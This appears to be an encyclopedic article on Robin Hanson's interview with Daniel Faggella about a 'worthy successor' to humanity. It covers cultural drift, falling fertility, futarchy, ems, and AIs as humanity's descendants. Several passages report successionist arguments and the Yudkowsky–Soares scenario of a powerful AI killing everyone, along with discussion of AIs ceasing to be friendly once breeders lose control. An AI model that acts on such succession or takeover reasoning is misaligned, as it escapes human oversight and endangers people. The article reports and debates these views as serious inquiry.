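# Robin Hanson's interview with Daniel Faggella on The Trajectory podcast

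## The interview, the two speakers and the question they discuss

"A Successor Must be Adaptive" is an interview with the American economist Robin Hanson about what may come after present civilization. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, released it on 28 November 2025 (some references wrongly list 2024) on his podcast, The Trajectory. The podcast covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, and what might follow it. The interview lasts two hours, one minute and 18 seconds. It is the sixteenth episode of the series Worthy Successor, in which Faggella asks guests what kind of intelligence would deserve to steer the future after humanity.

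According to the notes for The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson* (2025), Hanson holds that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilizations robust. He warns that unless humanity changes course radically, the present world order will probably collapse and something more adaptive will replace it. The replacement could be a population of machines, but it could just as well be another human culture, since a world order can collapse without the human species ending. The series is about posthuman minds, so Faggella and Hanson approached the idea of a "successor" differently, which is much of what makes the pairing interesting.

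The show notes, a recording on YouTube and a companion article on Faggella's website document the conversation. Hanson has also explained the reasoning behind his warning in blog posts and other interviews, including Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, which has a full transcript. The two men already knew each other's views, having spoken in August 2023 on AI in Business, another of Faggella's podcasts.

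### Robin Hanson

Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia and a former AI researcher. Nothing Human introduces him as the inventor of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. His university biography lists research topics far from ordinary economics, including self-deception in disagreement, reversible computation, the origin of life, the survival of humanity and interstellar colonization. He coined "the Great Filter" for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to become a civilization visible across space. He then estimated the filter's strength with a model of "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand and take over the space around them. His more recent subjects are AI risk, the worldwide fall in fertility, and what he regards as its underlying cause, cultural drift (change in a culture's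 norms and values that selection no longer corrects).

Two earlier bodies of work matter for the interview. One is *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as those people would. In a talk of the same title, Hanson approached the subject through the history of economic growth. He has suggested that the rate of growth has been speeding up over the long run, and that a further acceleration, with artificial intelligence as a leading candidate for the cause, could transform the economy. He typically reasons this way, looking for a regularity in a very long record and asking what would follow if it held.

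The other is his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson (2009) describes it in *About* as a blog on why people believe and do what they do, why they pretend otherwise, and "what our descendants might do, if they don't all die." The interview's title is similar in tone because it is a demand on descendants, with no reassurance about them.

"Explain the Sacred", one of the two essays that the show notes cite, comes from this blog. It is part of Hanson's theory of why people treat some things as beyond ordinary calculation, which he summarized in *Deflecting The Sacred*, a talk for the Foresight Institute. He argued that a thing is sacred because of the bond among the people who hold it sacred, and that this bond depends on their seeing it the same way. People who look at anything closely notice different details and start to disagree about it, so they look at sacred things abstractly, as if from a distance,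 even when the things are right in front of them. In his account, this agreement makes it very hard to change anything a group holds sacred, and his examples are democracy, family and religion.

The theory is relevant to a conversation about replacing humanity. If many people hold humanity sacred in this sense, they will resist comparing human beings in detail with a possible successor, even if the comparison would favour humanity. The theory explains this resistance but leaves open whether people have good reason for it.

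### Daniel Faggella and the worthy successor

Faggella is the founder of Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, which studies how businesses use AI. He is also one of the more persistent public voices on the purpose of AGI. He wrote the other essay in the show notes, "A Worthy Successor – The Purpose of AGI", which gives the series its name. He uses "worthy successor" to mean a posthuman intelligence so valuable that it ought to steer the future in place of humanity. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes a shorter version, an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value".

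Much of the argument depends on the word in brackets. Faggella treats moral value as something that comes with an AI's other powers, not as a separate item on the list that it might have or lack regardless of them. He uses "potentia" to mean the whole range of powers by which living things persist and act, and he regards potentia as what has moral worth. On this view, a human being matters more than a sea snail because it has more potentia, and the scale could extend beyond human beings.

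Faggella says a worthy successor must be conscious, meaning that it has inner experience, and must have autopoiesis. Biologists use that term for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts, but Faggella uses it to mean the capacity to keep developing new powers. Requiring consciousness rules out a machine civilization that spreads through the galaxy without experiencing anything, and requiring autopoiesis rules out a blissful mind that never develops further and would eventually meet something it could not survive.

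Faggella's case for aiming at such a thing, and not simply at a useful tool, starts from a forecast. He told Sutner and a colleague on a TechTarget podcast that humanity would most likely "fade out" not long after AGI arrived. If so, the people building AGI are choosing what comes after humanity, whether they intend to or not, and they should choose well. On this argument, the purpose of AGI is to pass what he calls "the torch of life" to an intelligence that could populate galaxies and reach parts of reality that humans do not understand.

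Faggella's case for choosing a successor carefully won't apply for someone who expects people to keep control of AI, since they have no need to pick one. His own forecast also leaves little choice. In the same conversation he said that he did not think people would have much control over how they fade out, though they might perhaps arrange "a nice way of bowing out". The less control they have, the weaker his case for choosing carefully. It depends on humanity being unable to keep its place but still able to influence what takes it, which is a narrower position than expecting people either to keep control or to have no influence.

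On the London Futurists podcast, Faggella discussed a three-by-three grid that he calls the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. One side sorts people by the future they want as machines grow more powerful, and the other by how they would get there. The two can vary independently. One person may want a posthuman successor and also want governments to hold AI back until somebody knows how to build a good one, while another may want AI to serve humans forever and see no reason for delay. The essay, then, is not a call to build AGI quickly. The idea of a worthy successor was in circulation well before Hanson's episode. Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024) has one chapter on whether humanity should eventually create AGI and another on what a worthy successor is. Six weeks after the Hanson interview came out, Faggella discussed the two traits again with the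 writer Robert Wright, who published the conversation as *AI After Us: The "Succession" Scenario* (2026).

People who find the replacement of humanity by artificial minds acceptable, or even good, are called successionists. Faggella gathered some of them one September at an invitation-only Worthy Successor symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. There, the former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI could remain a tool and help human beings flourish. Faggella told him he was brave to have come, since this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Carson was disputing the forecast that artificial minds will replace humanity, which is the usual view outside that room.

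The successionists' influence is harder to judge. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* groups Faggella with Google co-founder Larry Page. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Page argued at a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The same article quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of the idea, who thinks that few people hold it but that they occupy positions of great influence. That is one insider's impression, unsupported by any survey. The journalist Sigal Samuel has written about the movement for Vox and discussed on Vox's podcast, The Gray Area, how much it borrows from older religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. Hanson's theory of the sacred would predict something like this, since people who give up one sacred thing may well be attaching themselves to another.

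### What "adaptive" means in the title

Hanson uses "adaptive" in the evolutionary sense, not as the everyday compliment for someone who is flexible and copes well with change. A trait is adaptive if, in its environment, it raises the expected future prevalence of the lineage that carries it. The lineage may be a biological family, a culture that passes on its customs, or a line of machines that copy or design their own replacements.

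Small advantages are enough for one people to greatly outnumber another over time. Suppose two peoples start out equal in number, and one has a custom that makes it grow by 10% each generation while the other stays the same size. After 25 generations, the first will be more than ten times as numerous. This can happen without anyone intending or wanting it, and without the custom making anyone happier.

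Obedience, for example, can be adaptive without being admirable. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz recounts a conversation about changing values in which Hanson explains that environmental pressures once pushed people into what he calls farmer values, including a readiness to accept hierarchy and obey authority. A farming society whose members submitted to their superiors could hold land and raise an army, so it had an edge over one whose members did not. Many readers today would still not teach their children that submissiveness is a virtue.

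The same example shows why the definition includes the words "in its environment". A trait that helps its carriers in one environment may do nothing for them in the next, or may harm them. Hanson says that as people grew richer over the past few centuries, the pressures eased and people partly returned to the older ways of foragers. They remain "hyper-farmers" at work, among bosses and rules, but behave more like foragers at home, where they have democracy, travel and art.

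In that conversation Hanson called it his most confident prediction that "our descendants will be adaptive to their circumstances." Phrased this way, the title of the Faggella interview looks close to a truism. Lineages with maladaptive traits dwindle, so whatever exists in the distant future will have had traits that helped it survive. A participant named Katja was not reassured. She would be content to see changes in what people enjoy at a given moment, but not in what they want the world to be like. Asked for an example of a change that worried her, she suggested AIs that only want to make a profit. Hanson answered that people already want to make a profit. This shows that the motive is not new, but Katja was worried about AIs that have no other motive.

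The "must" in "A Successor Must be Adaptive" can be a prediction that no successor will last unless it is adaptive, or a standard by which being adaptive is part of what makes a successor worth having. The prediction gives some support to the standard, because even a splendid civilization is a successor only briefly if it dies out soon after taking over. But this shows at most that a good successor has to be adaptive. Faggella's two traits are meant to identify which of the many possible adaptive successors would be good.

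*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view a maladaptive culture is a problem. The culture's members have reason to mind if it dies out, but for humanity as a whole, the replacement of unfit cultures by fitter ones would seem to be healthy evolution. Hanson sounds afraid for humanity, and the paper's author cannot see what justifies that fear. The objection is fair, but it omits the possibility that the process itself is failing, which is what Hanson claims. In a passage that Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes, he says that cultural evolution works only while there is enough variety and selection pressure to keep up with environmental change and drift.

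### Other answers in the series

By 25 September 2026 Faggella had released 34 Worthy Successor interviews, about half of The Trajectory's 69 episodes at that time. The guests include philosophers, AI researchers, physicists and biologists, and they disagree even about what sort of question they are discussing. The British cosmologist Martin Rees, in the August 2025 episode "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", more or less took it for granted that machines would succeed humans. The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* (2025) presents humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new kind of intelligent design, in which artificial minds build their own successors. Rees considers the loss of the human species less tragic than wasting the chance of a far more diverse future. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in "AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them", is closer to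 ordinary opinion. His condition for a successor concerns the values it inherits from humans, while Rees's concerns whether it is conscious.

Hanson sets neither condition. The guest who contradicts him most directly is probably David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who until recently led a programme on mathematically verifiable AI at a British government research agency. In August 2026 he told Faggella that a worthy successor needs wisdom, which the show notes explicitly contrast with intelligence, sentience and survival. He uses "wisdom" to mean a grasp of facts about what ought to be, much as knowledge is a grasp of facts about what is. Hanson could accept this as a description of a good successor and still ask how long wise successors would last in competition with others that were merely prolific.

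On another of Faggella's series, the biologist Eörs Szathmáry drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same evolutionary premises. Szathmáry, who worked out the theory of major evolutionary transitions with John Maynard Smith, argued in September 2026 that the real danger of advanced AI is evolvability, rather than superintelligence or consciousness. Evolvability is the capacity of a population to produce heritable variation on which selection can act. A well-adapted lineage may have little of this capacity, but it would need it to stay adapted over a long enough period of changing conditions. If Szathmáry is right, the evolvability that would let artificial successors endure would also make them dangerous to the people who built them.

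## First future: present civilization declines and insular groups replace it

Hanson thinks human cultures are losing the kind of evolvability that Szathmáry fears in machines. According to The Trajectory's summary, he based his warning to Faggella on that loss. By then he had been writing about the problem for about two years. *My Culture Posts*, an index on his blog, lists more than 50 pieces up to February 2025, most of them from 2024. In his interview with Nothing Human, he said his best guess about the future was something like the fall of the Roman Empire. Population would peak and decline, followed by the economy and the rate of innovation. Eventually some small group that had kept growing would become the dominant civilization.

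### Cultural evolution and its four conditions

The argument starts from the claim, popularized by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, that humans owe their success as a species more to copying one another than to individual intelligence. *Cultural Evolution* (2015), a chapter in a handbook of evolutionary psychology, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Twenty people without equipment and 20 capuchin monkeys are parachuted into the Ituri Forest in central Africa, and the group with more survivors after six months wins. The people would probably lose, because few of them would know which plants are poisonous or how to make a net. Foragers know such things because earlier generations worked them out and passed them on.

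Hanson regards this copying as literally natural selection. Practices vary, people inherit them, and some practices help their carriers last and spread. Culture changes much faster than DNA because a person can learn from many people, including contemporaries. But before selection can improve anything, it has to stop things from getting worse. Hanson pictures each culture as a point in a space of possible cultures, with a region where cultures thrive. The region moves as circumstances change, and the points also wander. Enough points have to stay inside the region to multiply and replace those that fall out. Whether they do depends on how many points there are, how harmful it is to be outside the region, how fast the region moves and how fast the points wander. He compares this to a driver who can stay on a gently winding road but crashes if the bends come too quickly to respond.

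In the Nothing Human interview, Hanson compared these four conditions in 1700 with the same conditions today.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of about a thousand people | One elite culture on many important matters, or perhaps ten cultures on a generous count |
| Strength of selection | Famine, war and disease finished off cultures that made serious mistakes | Wealth, health and peace keep almost every culture alive |
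| Change in the environment | The world economy doubled about every 1,000 years | It doubles in less than 20 years |
| Change within cultures | Each generation tried to live as the last one had | Activists and youth movements deliberately seek change |

Nation-states did most of the merging. In the late 19th century, for example, the French state imposed a common language and a single market on many separate peasant communities. Similar campaigns elsewhere left one or two hundred national cultures, whose elites have since converged on what Hanson calls the monoculture. In *Our Big Oops*, a post from February 2025, he wrote that "cultures hardly ever die anymore." The monoculture still contains many cuisines and holidays, but he considers these differences shallow because they have little effect on whose way of life lasts. Fans of Harry Potter and fans of *The Lord of the Rings* live in much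 the same way, but the difference between them would matter if all the Harry Potter fans took a vow of celibacy.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson defined drift as change that selection has not favoured and that does not follow an evolved program, such as a built-in response to crowding or wealth. He sees no particular reason to expect such changes to be adaptive, and guesses that a thousand of them together will do harm.

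The partial return to forager values that Hanson described in the conversation recounted by Lantz looks like a programmed response to wealth. It could be maladaptive today, but by his own definition it would not be drift. The evidence for drift is also indirect. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, Hanson says his main evidence of a problem is how the four conditions compare with those of centuries ago. That comparison is a reason to think bad norms would go uncorrected, but it cannot show which modern norms are bad.

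### Why firms adapt while shared norms drift

Technology and business practices have improved enormously over the same three centuries. Hanson's explanation is that a firm can try a new production method by itself, but a society's members have to share many norms and laws. He compares these shared norms to the features that members of a species must have in common to mate. Such features can't vary much within a species, so they evolve mainly when some species flourish and others die out. He thinks this selection among species matters more than selection within them, because more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats with many small species, such as reefs and rainforests, than from large open habitats.

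Firms have cultures too, and these often go bad. According to *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, firms last less than 20 years on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Chief executives have the power and the incentive to repair a failing culture, yet two-thirds of their attempts fail. Hanson says average quality stays high only because new firms with good cultures keep arriving. The monoculture has no comparable supply of competitors. A reader of the post pointed out that firms on the index have usually been lucky, so many would decline even if their cultures stayed good. This weakens the evidence for cultural decay, though replacement could still explain much of the improvement in an industry.

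A more serious objection to the comparison with species is that single traits can spread or disappear without whole cultures dying. Many societies gave up slavery and survived. According to a philosophy encyclopedia's entry, also titled *Cultural Evolution*, people often confuse traits that individuals can possess with the culture of a group. The host of Nothing Human made a similar point about firms, saying that a finance department may learn more from other companies' finance departments than from its own company's engineers.

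Hanson replied that for each practice one should ask how large a group has to change together. His example was organ donation (presumably he meant paid donation), which he said only Iran allows. Other countries could copy Iran, but its results would have to be impressive enough to overcome their moral objections. The Slate Star Codex post *Cultural Evolution 2* gives him some support. It argues that countries copied industrialization because its advantage was enormous, and that it doesn't follow that moderately useful ideas will catch on. Imitation is probably weakest for norms about marriage and children, since their effects on a population take generations to appear. The objection therefore narrows Hanson's claim to practices that people must share and whose results are slow or hard to see.

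### Falling fertility and the slowing of innovation

Hanson arrived at the idea of cultural drift by studying fertility. He had noticed that a shrinking population would slow innovation, and when he looked for the causes of low birth rates, he found roughly half a dozen cultural trends, such as couples having children later and giving each child far more attention. In *The Insular Fertile Future* he adds that elite culture celebrates professional success more than success as a parent. Individuals are free to depart from these norms, but few do because they have little incentive to. He calls low fertility a symptom because he expects culture to go wrong in other ways even if birth rates recover. Low fertility is still the symptom that matters most to his forecast, because differences in fertility are the main selection pressure left on cultures.

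Some large countries are already losing population. *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* reports four years of decline in China and 15 in Japan. The United Nations projects that world population will peak around 2080, according to Nothing Human. Hanson finds it puzzling that so many cultural trends push fertility the same way, since random changes should push it in both directions. A monoculture could explain why countries move together, but not why they move towards smaller families.

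Hanson judges a culture by its expected future prevalence, so the monoculture's spread doesn't prove that it is adaptive. A culture whose members have too few children can keep growing only as long as other groups supply converts. In *Hanson-Caplan*, Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan introduces a conversation between the two economists about culture. One reader commented that Caplan took it for granted that Western culture is winning because it is better, a view that is hard to square with Hanson's forecast.

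Hanson draws the link between population and innovation from growth economics. In *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, he argues that two forces roughly cancel out in a growing economy. Inventors use up the easiest ideas first, but a larger and richer world can pursue more ideas. When the economy shrinks, the second force no longer makes up for the first. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which output is Y = A^a × N, where A is the level of technology and N is population, and A rises each year by an amount proportional to N^b × A^c. If N falls exponentially, the growth rate of A does too, and consumption per person levels off.

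After a reader protested that less innovation is not the same as none, Hanson added an explanation to the post, in which he assumes that total innovation so far is proportional to all economic activity so far. If output doubled every 20 years up to its peak and then halved every 50, all the activity after the peak would come to two and a half times all the activity before it. Innovation would continue, and the total would eventually reach three and a half times its level at the peak. On this assumption, centuries of decline would yield about as much innovation as 36 more years of growth.

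The assumption is less secure. Jones describes his results as a possibility, not a forecast. Nothing Human also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, who doubt that science and engineering depend so heavily on population size. Boyd thinks specialized institutions have made innovation less sensitive to population, and would worry more if only 100,000 people were left. Hanson replied that Boyd probably did not know the relevant economics. This is a weak answer, because the economic models leave open how far better institutions could compensate for fewer people. Hanson does accept that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going if it arrived before the decline had gone too far.

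### The Amish and the Haredim as heirs

Hanson expects insular groups with large families to inherit the world. These groups limit outside influence enough to keep most of their children. His usual examples are the Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts modern technology, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. The Amish refuse to own cars partly to keep members from traveling far and mixing with other people. Hanson says he has known plenty of unconventional groups that were not insular, and that their children went off to college and became unconventional in some other way.

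*The Amish have been breeding themselves for plainness* (2022), a blog post, quotes an estimate that the Amish population more than doubled from 177,910 in 2000 to 373,620 in 2022. Families had five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children joined the church as adults.

A group of n people that doubles every T years reaches N people after T × log2(N/n) years, where log2(N/n) is the number of doublings. Hanson puts the Amish at 400,000. They would need 14.3 doublings to reach 8 billion, roughly the present world population, which would take about 286 years at 20 years per doubling and about 429 years at 30. They could become a majority sooner if the rest of the world's population declined. If it halved every 50 years, starting now, and the Amish doubled every 20, the Amish would overtake it after about 204 years, when each group would have about 470 million people.

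These dates depend heavily on how many children stay in the group. In a simple model with a generation of 25 years, five children per couple and 85% of them staying, each generation is 5 × 0.85 ÷ 2 = 2.125 times as large as the last. The group doubles every 23 years and reaches 8 billion in about 330 years. If 60% stay, reaching 8 billion takes about 610 years. If 85% stay but couples have three children, it takes about 1,020 years. With five children per couple and 40% staying, the group doesn't grow.

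Amish growth may already have slowed. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, there were about 5,000 Amish in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, a doubling every 16 years. Between 2013 and the 2022 estimate, the rate was closer to one doubling every 22 years, although the sources may not count people in the same way. However, more Amish children now stay in the community than in the past, according to the 2022 blog post. One speculative genetic theory is that this is partly because those least suited to a plain life have left over the generations.

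Hanson's historical precedent is early Christianity, which he says doubled every 20 years for three centuries. Those 15 doublings would make a group about 33,000 times larger. The precedent shows that a small sect can sustain such growth for centuries. But Christianity grew largely by conversion, while the Amish grow almost entirely by having children, so Christianity's growth is poor evidence that high birth rates can last for 300 years.

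It is also unclear whether the Amish could stay the same while becoming a thousand times more numerous. They would run out of farmland and have to live in cities, among the influences they now avoid. They also rely on the surrounding society for advanced medicine and manufactured goods, which they would have to produce themselves or do without. Some of this is consistent with Hanson's forecast, since he expects a rich society to lose the ability to make many things as it shrinks. He also expects the groups that replace it to eventually redevelop technology and trade, grow rich, form a new monoculture and decline too.

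The host of Nothing Human suggested a gentler outcome, in which secular society survives indefinitely by absorbing people who leave fertile religious groups. European cities once made up for their shortage of births with migrants in a similar way. Hanson answered that people leave such groups because a large, rich civilization attracts them. After it had shrunk, he thought, they might form less strict offshoots but would have no reason to recreate modern science or open debate. This is plausible once the old civilization has almost disappeared. But during the long decline beforehand, people who left would slow the religious groups' growth and sustain the society they joined, so the date of any takeover is very uncertain.

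Fertility could also recover. *The Insular Fertile Future* considers faster genetic evolution, a shift in global cultural attitudes and cheap robots to help raise children, and calls them all faint hopes. In *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America*, Kevin Drum dismisses Hanson's search for what makes insular groups successful, writing that the recipe for high fertility is simply to keep women at home and poorly educated. If he is right, an easy recovery is less likely, because most modern societies would refuse to do this. But his explanation also suggests why many daughters of insular groups might want to leave.

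Hanson describes the Amish and the Haredim as reliable people who keep their promises and help their neighbours, but he objects to the future they would bring because they do not share the value he cares about most, open intellectual inquiry. He also expects democracy and gender equality to lose ground. Faggella's first reaction was that this did not sound so bad compared with human extinction, and Hanson conceded that he had little to say to people who don't care what the world is like in several centuries.

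### Proposed remedies

In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, Hanson lists eight ways to improve the four conditions, including a return to premodern rates of war, much slower economic growth and social disgrace for cultural activists. He ran polls on how desirable, helpful, easy and likely each was. The two with the best combined scores were letting capitalism run all cultural choices and splitting the world into dozens of insular cultures that would still trade.

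The first would let firms compete over matters that shared norms now settle. In the most extreme version Hanson has suggested, for-profit orphanages could raise children and sell them at 18, which laws against slavery forbid. A milder version would give parents a share of their children's later earnings, to make having children more financially rewarding. He knows that most people hate such ideas. In *The End of Culture* he dismisses both fragmentation and a return to premodern hardship as terrible or infeasible, and favours deliberately steering culture.

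His preferred means is futarchy, a form of government he invented in which people agree on a measure of success and use betting markets to choose policies. Traders bet on how the measure will turn out with and without a proposal. If traders expect a better result with the proposal, the government adopts it. To prevent collapse, Hanson would give perhaps 30% of the measure's weight to a distant goal that a declining civilization could not reach, such as having a million people live in space, and the rest to ordinary goals such as peace and income. The distant goal has to be one that people can hold sacred, because he thinks they would then be ashamed to abandon it when it required sacrifices.

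Hanson proposed futarchy about 25 years ago, but it has had only small trials, and nobody knows which policies would make a culture more adaptive. He therefore wants to practise on companies, with linked markets that forecast how changes in a firm's culture would affect its share price. Success there would be encouraging but limited evidence, because a share price gives feedback within months, while a civilization may take centuries to fail. People would also have to let a government push their values in directions they had not chosen. The host said handing such decisions to futarchy felt scary. Hanson agreed that it should, but said handing them over in any other way should feel just as scary.

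Cultural experiments would require less of the majority. *The Insular Fertile Future* proposes that the dominant culture encourage new subcultures that keep most of its values but try different approaches to marriage and parenting. Hanson mentions home schooling and polyamory as signs that such groups can exist, though one reader complained that he gave no evidence that polyamory raises fertility. He has since suggested that societies subsidize cults so that people form 10 or 100 times as many, because very few become both fertile and lasting. But most people want nothing to do with groups that break their deepest moral rules, and those are the groups that would add the variety Hanson thinks is missing. Hanson introduced a post called "Directed Culture Trials" on 15 October 2026 by writing that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation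 "besides mass death and fragmentation".

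## Second future: artificial minds become humanity's descendants

Hanson thinks artificial minds might restore adaptation if they arrive before the decline has gone too far. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he writes that most people strongly oppose letting capitalism control much more of human life, but seem less bothered about letting it control a world of AIs. Competition could then select among AI cultures strongly enough to end cultural drift. In this future, machines rather than the Amish and the Haredim inherit the world. Hanson regards those machines as humanity's descendants and thinks people should judge them by the same standards as other descendants.

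### Why Hanson counts AIs as descendants

Hanson made the claim most directly in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of that person code for behaviour, including the behaviour of descendants. DNA carried most of this information for billions of years, but he says culture has carried most of it in humans for at least the last ten thousand. AI developers want their systems to share the human world, so they give the systems tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty. AIs that help build better AIs will tend to pass on these tendencies, which are human genes by Hanson's definition.

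Hanson compares AIs to people who leave Earth, but he thinks AIs are emigrating into a larger space of possible minds. A ban on emigration could stop settlers in space from eventually outnumbering the people who stayed behind. It would not help one lineage against another, because nobody has settled in space yet and everyone's lineage is still on Earth. In one of the conversations that Lantz paraphrased, Hanson called Earth humans an "infertile faction", meaning that, unlike with a family, people can favour the group without spreading their own genes or culture.

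The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that AIs will never have human genes. Hanson said they could still inherit human culture, including choices such as democracy over autocracy. Mowshowitz answered that nobody knows how to make them do so.

*On Evolved Values* (2021), one of Hanson's own essays, contains a harder objection. He imagines people whose actions make the colour purple more common. If purple does nothing for the other traits that led them to promote it, those traits will dwindle and purple will probably follow, so these people aren't winning the evolutionary game. People who teach AIs to love music could be in a similar position. Hanson could answer that AIs would also inherit the habit of teaching their successors, so the music would no longer depend on humans, but that wouldn't preserve the people. To call the result reproduction, he has to treat culture as nearly everything that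 matters in a lineage, and evolutionary theory can't settle what anyone should identify with.

### The argument from changing values

Even if AIs are descendants, people might dislike what they become. Hanson replies that this has always been true of descendants. He told Mowshowitz that ancient people would have been upset to see their descendants stop worshipping their gods, talk back to authority, and care more about romance than about duty to family. Mowshowitz thought most ancient people would come to approve of modern values if they had time to reflect, since many of their own customs had practical purposes that no longer apply. Hanson doubted that people had held their attitudes to marriage, war or death for practical reasons. He also said that arguments rarely change values and people mostly go along with a changing world.

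He has long held a version of this view. In a comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) wrote that worries about AI depend little on how artificial or intelligent our descendants will be. He attributed these worries to accelerating change, which increases conflict between generations.

In September 2025 Hanson used the argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on the day they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) summarizes their case in three steps. Training an AI reveals little about what it will want once it is powerful. Most of the things it could want would lead it to kill everyone. Few possible minds feel joy or have any other value, so the AIs that remained probably wouldn't either. Hanson objects that this reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including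 biological ones. Some people told him that AIs would change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. He replied that culture makes humans quite pliable, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than how much the creatures involved experience.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human values would stay the same without AI, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of change would be equally large. Each human generation has had much the same brain and body as the one before, and has learned its values while living among its elders. History shows how far values can move within those limits, which is weak evidence about minds that have neither a human brain and body nor a human upbringing.

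In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson misses much of what people fear about AI, but is more interested in Hanson's suggestion that the human future might not be "aligned" with present values either. In Carlsmith's summary of Hanson, values have changed mainly through competition, chance and economic or technological change, and less through rational reflection. A person can accept this history without wanting values to keep changing this way. Carlsmith's alternative is a wiser civilization that would change its values through reflection.

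In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog proposes transferring most high-stakes decisions to AIs that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments, but only after the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. This would allow values to change without competition determining the direction. Hanson's doubts about the power of argument still apply, however. Unless reflection also helped these AIs compete, something would have to protect them from rivals that spent less time on ethics.

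### What selection would do to later minds

Hanson accepts that AIs may not keep the values people give them. In *On Evolved Values* he starts from the premise that evolution favours creatures that act as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Humans do this through a mess of habits and desires that they understand poorly. These may work badly in an unfamiliar environment, but a creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to have them. Hanson therefore expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will directly and consciously value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

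The prediction applies to artificial minds as well as biological ones, and to many kinds of society. If a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who win its approval. The same reasoning applies to an objection by Maarten Boudry, which a reader posted below Hanson's 2025 piece. Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding, in which people control reproduction and select for friendliness. Friendly AIs are compatible with Hanson's theory, but in that theory friendliness is a way of getting copied, and it would stop being useful if the breeders lost control.

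In that case, AIs will keep laughter and liberty in the long run only if these help them multiply or at least don't get in the way. Hanson told Mowshowitz that evolution can settle into more than one stable state, depending on where it starts. Cities stay where earlier people founded them, and programmers keep using old computer languages. Human values could last as similar legacies. But he concedes in the essay that the conditions for such a state may be hard to maintain, and that the state may drift. The legacies that survive may not be the ones people care about most.

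### Ems, the successor Hanson has described in most detail

Hanson's most concrete picture of artificial descendants is in *The Age of Em* (Oxford University Press, June 2016). To make an em, engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections. They would combine the scan with models of how each type of cell handles signals, and run the result on a computer. If the cell models were good enough, the em would behave as the original person would. The engineers wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as someone can copy a program without knowing how it works.

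Copying transforms the economy. Suppose an hour of an em's work sells for $20, while the computing, energy and upkeep for that hour cost $1. Anyone who makes another copy gains $19 an hour, so people keep making copies until the extra labour pushes the hourly price down to about $1. Human wages can stay well above subsistence because it takes about 20 years to raise a worker, and the economy can grow in the meantime. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson says that people could make digital minds much faster than the economy could grow, so wages would quickly fall to subsistence if regulation allowed it.

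Employers who could hire any number of copies of the best lawyer would have little reason to hire the second best. In his book, Hanson therefore expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, selected for being productive and for coping well with life as an em. Most humans would have no em descendants, in the narrow sense of copies of themselves. They could no longer earn much by working and would have to live on investments, charity or state support.

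The book has typical ems running about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so an em would live through a year in just under nine hours. It also suggests that the economy might double roughly every month. Twelve doublings in a year would make it 2^12, or 4,096, times as large, whereas today's world economy grows by about 3% a year. But a month would feel like 83 years to a typical em, so ems would see the economy double about once in a long human lifetime, which is slower than the change people experience now. It therefore matters that Hanson counts experience instead of clock time, since two thousand years of em history would pass in two years for a human.

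It is less clear whether ems would cure cultural drift. Hanson expects selection to become much stronger, because poor digital minds could die from poverty, disease and war as people did centuries ago. Disease might be easy to prevent in a virtual world, but an em that couldn't pay for its computer would still stop running. Hanson sees no reason for internal drift to slow down. He thinks cultural variety could rise or fall, since easy communication would favour a single culture, but different groups might handle the transition differently. A population copied from fewer than a thousand people would be a narrow base for the variety he wants.

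### What changes if AI comes from training

Today's leading AI systems are trained on large amounts of data rather than built from brain scans. In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, recorded about ten years after the book came out, Hanson said it wasn't obvious that ems would be the first human-level AI, but there was still a substantial chance they would be. He wrote about them because people know so much about human brains, which makes ems easier to predict than other kinds of AI. He also thought that if the future deserves a hundred books, a scenario with a 1% chance deserves one.

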